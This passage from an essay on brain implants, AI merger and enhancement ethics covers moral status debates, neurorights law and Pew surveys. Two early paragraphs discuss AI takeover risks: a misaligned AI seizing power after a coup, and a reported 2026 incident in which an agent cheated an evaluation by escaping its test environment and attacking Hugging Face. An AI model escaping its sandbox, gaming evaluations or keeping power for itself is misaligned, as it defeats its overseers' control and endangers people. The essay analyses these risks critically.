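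Merger would do little against a leader whose machines were already openly loyal. If the AI had hidden loyalties, merger could make matters much worse, because the same compromised AI might be advising a large part of the population through brain implants. Musk's argument works best against exclusive access. If courts, legislators and ordinary citizens had AI as good as the leaders', they would be more likely to discover a plot and organise against it. Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to share access to powerful capabilities, but those groups would not need implants.

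A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. A comment on the version of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that if an AI seized a country for somebody and then handed over power as instructed, that would be evidence that alignment worked. But anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned AI could very easily keep power for itself. This seems right, and it means that the leader of an AI-enabled coup takes a risk that ordinary coup leaders don't.

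### Three possible rulers

The dispute about merger is partly about who would end up in charge. Harari originally expected an enhanced elite to rule. Unenhanced people could instead rule by owning the AI, or AI could rule by itself.

Rule by an enhanced elite has the least evidence behind it. Rich people do want enhancement. Olson reports that venture capital investment in neurotechnology grew from $293 million to $2.3 billion in a decade, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wants to delay having children until implants could boost their intelligence. But Olson also quotes Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, who doesn't expect electrodes to reach the brain broadly enough in our lifetimes and considers drugs such as LSD and psilocybin more promising for research on the brain's ability to rewire itself.

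AI's unenhanced owners are already in a much stronger position. They can keep their best models private and choose who gets the restricted ones, and Musk can outvote every other shareholder in the company that owns xAI. They are still far from ruling a country, because AI companies compete with one another and have to obey courts, and governments can regulate them. Owners would come much closer if one company gained a long lead, or if a government came to depend on a single company's AI for its army and administration.

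Some evidence also suggests that AI is becoming harder to control. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models tried to cheat on an internal evaluation by breaking out of a test environment, getting onto the internet and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a more cautious view from Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group. He pointed out that the models had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

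He is right that this was not a takeover, since OpenAI stopped the models and people had not lost control. His point about goals is less reassuring, because the models did the damage while pursuing a task people had given them. A more capable AI with an assigned task could be just as dangerous if shutting it down would prevent it from finishing, and people might lose control that way.

Only merger would make an enhanced elite possible. It would also give the owners of AI more control over their customers, unless customers could choose their own models, refuse updates and keep their brain data. Musk hopes that merger would keep AI acting on human wishes, but it would probably come too late to prevent an uncontrolled AI, and it would connect such an AI directly to human brains.

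Given who owns and supplies the technology today, merger looks more likely to concentrate control of advanced AI than to spread it. That could change if people ran capable AIs on computers they controlled and used implants that worked with any such AI. But most of the protection against concentrated control would then come from the AI, which people could use without an implant.

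## Equal rights and fair access between enhanced and unenhanced people

An enhanced elite may be the least likely of the possible rulers, but it raises a problem about equal rights that the others don't. Hardly anyone thinks the owners of AI companies are entitled to extra rights because they are richer than other people. But people who could reason far better than everyone else might claim that their ability entitled them to extra rights, and philosophers disagree about whether they would be wrong.

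The dispute is about moral status, which determines how much a being's interests count and what others may do to it. Suppose Vera has an implant that lets her reason far better than any human alive, and Tom has no implant. A disease starts to affect people like Vera, and researchers could find a cure only through an experiment that would kill Tom. No ethics committee would allow this today. Philosophers disagree about whether Vera's abilities would make the experiment permissible.

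### Fukuyama's human essence

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) argues in *Transhumanism*, an essay for *Foreign Policy* magazine, that equality might be the first victim of enhancement. People differ in skin colour, beauty and intelligence, yet liberal societies give them equal rights. He thinks they do this because they believe everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than these differences. Enhancement is meant to change that essence. Once Vera has changed hers, she and Tom no longer share what made them equals, and she may claim rights that he doesn't have.

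In his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama calls the human essence "Factor X". According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Tom still has all of these, and so does Vera, unless the implant has damaged her emotions. *Transhumanism and Moral Equality* similarly argues that anyone who counts as a person now will still count as one after other people are enhanced. In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a fixed human essence exists, because the human gene pool is always changing. He also denies that a being needs such an essence to have value.

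Fukuyama is more convincing about politics. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, women and black people did not qualify. Fukuyama points out that the most serious political fights in American history have been over who counts as fully human. Rights depend partly on what powerful people believe, and Vera might believe she is superior even without a good argument for it.

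### Buchanan's threshold

Buchanan, who expects everyone to share the gains from enhancement, offers Tom a better defence. The philosopher Nicholas Agar explains it in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2012) before arguing against it. On this view, a person is a being that can act on reasons and hold others to account for what they do, and all persons have the same moral status, however well they reason.

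Buchanan's threshold works like the voting age, which gives a 60-year-old no more votes than an 18-year-old. Wealth is different because every extra dollar makes someone richer. Vera reasons much better than Tom, but both are past the threshold, so she is an enhanced person and not a higher kind of being, and the experiment is as wrong as it was before. Buchanan admits that people might have failed to imagine a higher status, but he won't accept that one exists until somebody explains what it would take to reach it.

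### Agar's language school

Agar thinks there probably is a higher status. He borrows the distinction between strong and weak thresholds from Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford. Once someone passes a strong threshold, no further improvement changes their status. Moderate improvements beyond a weak threshold don't change it either, but a large enough one does. Agar compares weak thresholds to the divisions between introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but someone who knows much more Spanish than they do belongs in the advanced class. Everyone alive today might be in the intermediate class, and Vera might be the first person to move up.

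His evidence is that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since reasoning can always improve, he finds it unlikely that the levels stop at human beings. He also explains why nobody can describe the next level. If reaching it requires a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning would already have reached it. He concludes that we should trust sincere beings who are much cleverer than we are, just as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him.

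This could be very bad for Tom. Agar accepts that it can be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, but not to kill a person for the sake of a medical advance, though researchers may kill monkeys for that purpose. If Tom is protected because he can reason, he keeps his protection when Vera arrives, but if he is protected because nobody ranks above him, he loses it. Agar prefers the second explanation, since people already accept sacrificing lower beings to benefit higher ones. He also doesn't expect Tom to get much in return. Rhesus monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would give a monkey an expensive new treatment ahead of a human patient. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating people like Vera.

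The pattern is weak evidence because each earlier step up brought a new kind of ability. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and people can also give reasons. Vera only has more of an ability that Tom already has. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't work well either, because they gain nothing when Agar accepts their claim about 0.999 recurring, whereas Vera might get a cure if Tom accepted her claim about moral status. That prospect could bias her even if she is sincere.

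### Douglas's alternative

Douglas agrees with Agar that Buchanan's reply fails. Buchanan relies on the equality of all persons, but every person alive has abilities within a fairly narrow range. Their equality is compatible with both a weak and a strong threshold, so it doesn't show what status someone far outside that range would have. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further, arguing that if there is only one top status, the radically enhanced would take it and everyone else would drop to partial status. But Terrill defines "post-persons" as beings with a higher status than ordinary persons, and so assumes most of what Buchanan denies.

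Douglas himself accepts that Tom might lose some protection, but argues that the distribution of protection across all beings need not be worse as a result, since Vera gains some. Suppose it is permissible today to kill either of them only if this saves at least 1,000 other people. After the enhancement, the threshold falls to 800 for Tom and rises to 3,000 for Vera. The average rises from 1,000 to 1,900, but a gap of 2,200 opens between them. Whether this is worse overall depends on how much equality matters, and protection was already unequal across beings, since sheep had far less than Tom.

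Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, also replies to Agar. Human beings have made monkeys worse off partly by mistreating them, but Agar assumes that the enhanced would never mistreat anyone. The fair comparison is therefore with a world in which people treated monkeys exactly as morality requires, which might include compensating them properly. Even harm without compensation could be outweighed. Douglas imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that has only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong.

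These replies show that Agar hasn't proved his conclusion. But a voter in Tom's position could accept all of them and still have a good reason to vote against creating people like Vera, because he would be the one harmed.

The debate also concerns enhancements well beyond what existing implants can do. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes a distinction that Agar makes elsewhere between moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to what is possible for human beings now, and radical enhancement, to levels that greatly exceed this. Agar endorses moderate enhancement, but no implant has yet improved a healthy person's thinking even to that degree.

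Merger is also a problem for any theory that ties moral status to how much reasoning a person can do. If a remote AI did most of Vera's reasoning, such a theory would imply that she had higher moral status than Tom until her subscription lapsed, when they would become equals. That seems a good reason to think that moral status depends on something else.

### What the enhanced may do and what they would do

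Agar deliberately leaves out the danger that most people think of first, that enhanced people will do things to the unenhanced that morality forbids. He assumes that the enhanced impose only permissible sacrifices, so his argument is about what Vera is morally permitted to do to Tom, whereas Harari fears what she would do. Vera might be too kind to allow the experiment even if Agar is right that it is permissible. If Buchanan is right, she is not permitted to use Tom in it, but she might do so anyway, as slave owners did such things to people who met every requirement for being a person.

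*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes two possible dangers. Enhanced people might become so different from others that they could no longer sympathise with them, or a ruthless businessman might suppress his altruism to become more efficient. These claims about how people would behave are speculative. A better memory, for example, doesn't obviously make anyone crueller. The elite's behaviour would probably depend more on whether other people could still restrain them.

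Another of Douglas's dangers is that enhanced people might have the right to exclude the unenhanced from politics. Adults run political systems too complicated for children, and they don't let children vote. If enhanced people could cooperate in far more sophisticated ways, they might have the same right to set up a system that Tom couldn't follow and to leave him out of it. This version of the argument is the most relevant to the fear of a caste, because it would justify taking away the vote, which may be the unenhanced majority's best protection.

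However, democracies have been moving in the other direction. In 2018 Spain gave the vote back to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities, without first testing whether they understood the electoral system. Voting lets people defend their interests, and Tom would need that more if his rulers were much cleverer than he was. Children also gain the vote when they grow up, whereas Tom would be denied it for life.

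### Banning the upgrade

A ban on enhancement would block the first step in Harari's argument, in which medicine moves from healing people to upgrading them. Douglas reads Fukuyama and other critics of enhancement as wanting governments to prohibit or discourage it in general. Supporters of a ban could appeal to a strong precautionary principle, under which a policy with a serious risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Douglas replies that refusing enhancement might also have serious risks, such as failing to solve climate change in time, in which case the principle would rule out both choices.

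He also doubts that every advantage is unfair. In his example, a student named Jane can't afford the latest textbook, but she can get a drug that improves her thinking. The drug would help her compete with richer classmates who already have an unfair advantage, and a general ban would take that help away. He suggests that governments could permit enhancement in general and restrict the harmful types.

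Rich people could also evade a national ban by having the operation abroad, as Phil Kennedy did in Belize. The ban wouldn't affect AI owners who aren't enhanced.

A moratorium, which stops sales for a fixed period, would give regulators time to study the risks. But implants will probably get cheaper only if companies make many of them. If sales to healthy people stopped for ten years, the first buyers afterward might face similar prices to those before the moratorium, and the gap between rich and poor would open ten years later.

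### Paying for everyone

Public funding addresses the objection's second step, that only an elite could afford an upgrade. Neuralink once estimated that each operation would cost it $10,500. At that price, implants for all of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $2.8 trillion. Spread over ten years, that is $280 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of what Americans spend on health care. At $50,000 each, the figure in Neuralink's later plan, the total would be $13.5 trillion, more than a quarter of health spending over the same period. A rich country could afford the first total if the implants worked, but the second would be very hard to justify. Neither total includes the cost of replacements.

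Buchanan wants governments to put significant public money into enhancement research. According to Douglas, Buchanan expects enhancement to raise productivity, which would give governments a selfish reason to pay for it, much like their reason to pay for schools. If machines did the work and that reason disappeared, voters would have to demand the money as a right, and the plan would work only where they still had the power to do so.

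James Hughes, a sociologist who has led the IEET, the institute that published Rothblatt's essay, makes that demand part of a political programme. His democratic transhumanism holds that people should be free to enhance themselves and that the state should ensure enhancements are safe and available to everyone. It therefore addresses both the price of enhancement and equal standing. IEET's *Humanism for personhood* argues that rights should belong to persons, whatever their gender, race or genome. It calls the opposite view "human-racism" and compares the coming struggle to the campaigns to abolish slavery and win women the vote.

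The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because when opponents of equality insisted that women and Africans were biologically less capable than white men, campaigners could answer that this was false. If Vera's implant worked, she would be more capable than Tom, and Hughes would need Buchanan's threshold to explain why that didn't matter. Hughes's programme also needs a government willing to tax the enhanced and the owners of AI, so it can prevent a caste from forming but would have trouble removing one that already controlled the state.

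### Spreading inventions between countries

National programmes would do little for people in countries too poor to pay for them. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, by Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, warns that people with access to a powerful invention could dominate or exclude those without it. The paper proposes an international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would offer prizes and longer patents for inventions that reduce injustice. If a useful invention spread too slowly, the institute could license other companies to make it and compensate the patent owner.

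This would shorten the wait for access whenever a patent was causing it. If an ability doubled every five years, cutting a 20-year wait to five would reduce the leaders' advantage from 16 times to two. A licence wouldn't fix a shortage of surgeons. It also wouldn't help other manufacturers copy the AI behind an implant, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping them secret. Powerful countries would also have to let the institute override their own companies, and they would have the most to lose from doing so.

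The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, of Columbia University, wants human rights law to protect access to enhancement. The Neurorights Foundation, which he helped to start, proposes five rights, including mental privacy, free will and fair access to mental augmentation. Under the last of these, national and international rules would guarantee equal access.

Such a right would give people who couldn't afford an upgrade a legal claim to one, but it doesn't specify which upgrade. A government might claim to provide fair access by giving everyone a basic implant five years after the rich got a better one. If most of the added intelligence came from the AI, a right to the device would be of little use without a right to a good model. And if "mental augmentation" includes AI on a phone, enforcing the right to phone-based AI would help most people more than any surgery would.

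### The law in 2026

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment.

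That ruling shows the protection of brain data has some legal force, but the amendment doesn't give Chileans any right to enhancement. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to brain data in 2024, and those laws don't cover access to enhancement either. Legislators have so far protected people from companies that might read their brain activity, which is a more immediate problem than a shortage of implants for healthy people.

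The UNESCO Recommendation on neurotechnology covers enhancement. Delegates adopted it in Samarkand on 5 November 2025, according to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), and it entered into force a week later. It is non-binding guidance for national policy. Inside Privacy reports that it recommends that governments prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use enhancement, as well as uses that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. It also recommends that governments draw up guidance on which uses are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions.

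The Recommendation calls for neurotechnology to be widely available and says it should not create or reinforce inequalities. CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* describes the promise more narrowly, as equitable access to therapeutic technologies. UNESCO is therefore more concerned with limiting enhancement that makes people unequal, while the Neurorights Foundation would guarantee everyone a share of enhancement.

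The clause on equal opportunity could be read very strictly. Any implant that gave its owner a large advantage at work would then undermine equal opportunity until most people had one, so a government would have to ban the early sales that might bring the price down. A milder reading would allow those sales but stop universities, for example, from favouring applicants with implants. The Recommendation might still matter in court or as a model for later laws. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

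### The right to refuse

A guarantee of access can make life harder for people who don't want an implant. For example, ten clerks at an insurance office might each handle ten claims a day. While implants are expensive, a clerk who doesn't want one can expect most of his colleagues to go without one too. If a free implant then lets clerks handle twelve claims a day and nine of them accept it, the employer may raise everyone's target to twelve. The tenth clerk can still refuse brain surgery, but he would then face a poor performance review.

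Douglas describes this kind of competitive pressure as a soft form of coercion. He also thinks a government might eventually make an enhancement compulsory if it raises productivity, since the belief that primary schools raise productivity helped make schooling compulsory. The more convincing the economic case for publicly funding an enhancement, the more tempted a government will be to require it.

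UNESCO's Recommendation supports workers who decline enhancement by giving people the right to decide at any time whether to use neurotechnology. The UK National Commission for UNESCO says that use at work must be strictly voluntary, with clear ways to opt in and out. Some American states already forbid employers to require implants. A law could also forbid employers to ask about them, just as US law has restricted the use of genetic information in hiring since 2008.

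But an employer that can count claims doesn't need to ask about an implant. To protect the clerk fully, the law would have to keep the target at ten, and the office would lose much of the benefit of having enhanced staff. A compromise might forbid dismissal for refusing an implant but let faster clerks earn more. That would protect the clerk's job but not his chances of promotion. The conflict is mildest when the extra ability comes from software that people can use without surgery, because someone who refuses an implant then gives up very little.

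Opting out later is even harder because removing electrodes from the brain, unlike putting down a phone, takes another operation. A right to stop at any time would need at least an off switch that the user controls and someone to pay for the removal.

### What Americans expect

The American public shares much of Harari's fear. The Pew Research Center has asked about brain chips for healthy people in two large surveys, one in 2016 and one published in March 2022. The 2016 survey described surgeons implanting a chip that would make people much better at concentrating and processing information. McKnight's Senior Living reports that survey's result on inequality. The later figures come from Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement*, and Engadget's *Many Americans distrust emerging technology, new study finds* (2022) dates the interviews to November 2021.

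| Survey | US adults | What they judged | Expected more inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 4,000 | Whether inequality would increase because only the wealthy could get chips at first | 73% |
| November 2021 | 10,260 | How widespread use would affect the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans | 57% |

The first item supplied a reason for inequality to rise, which probably encouraged people to agree. The second was about a time when chips were already widespread. Because the items differed, the fall from 73 to 57 per cent doesn't show that people had become less worried. On the second item, only 10 per cent thought the income gap would shrink, and three in ten expected little effect. But 70 per cent thought it likely that chips would go too far in eliminating natural differences between people. Many Americans evidently fear that chips would make incomes too unequal and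 people too similar in other ways.

In the later survey, 78 per cent said they would not want a chip to process information better, and 20 per cent said they would. 59 per cent said that an off switch would make widespread use more acceptable. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reports this as six in ten being willing to consider a chip they could turn on and off, but people can find the chips more acceptable without wanting one themselves.

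If people acted on these answers, most Americans would stay unenhanced by choice even if implants were free, so public funding would not close the gap. But they might not, since six in ten thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip once chips were widespread. On regulation, half worried more that the government would not go far enough, and 47 per cent that it would go too far. Most Democrats were in the first group and most Republicans in the second.

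Both surveys are now old. Pew finished the second one a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before Arbaugh received Neuralink's first implant. Respondents had to imagine the device, and they had seen neither a working implant nor an AI they might feel they had to keep up with.
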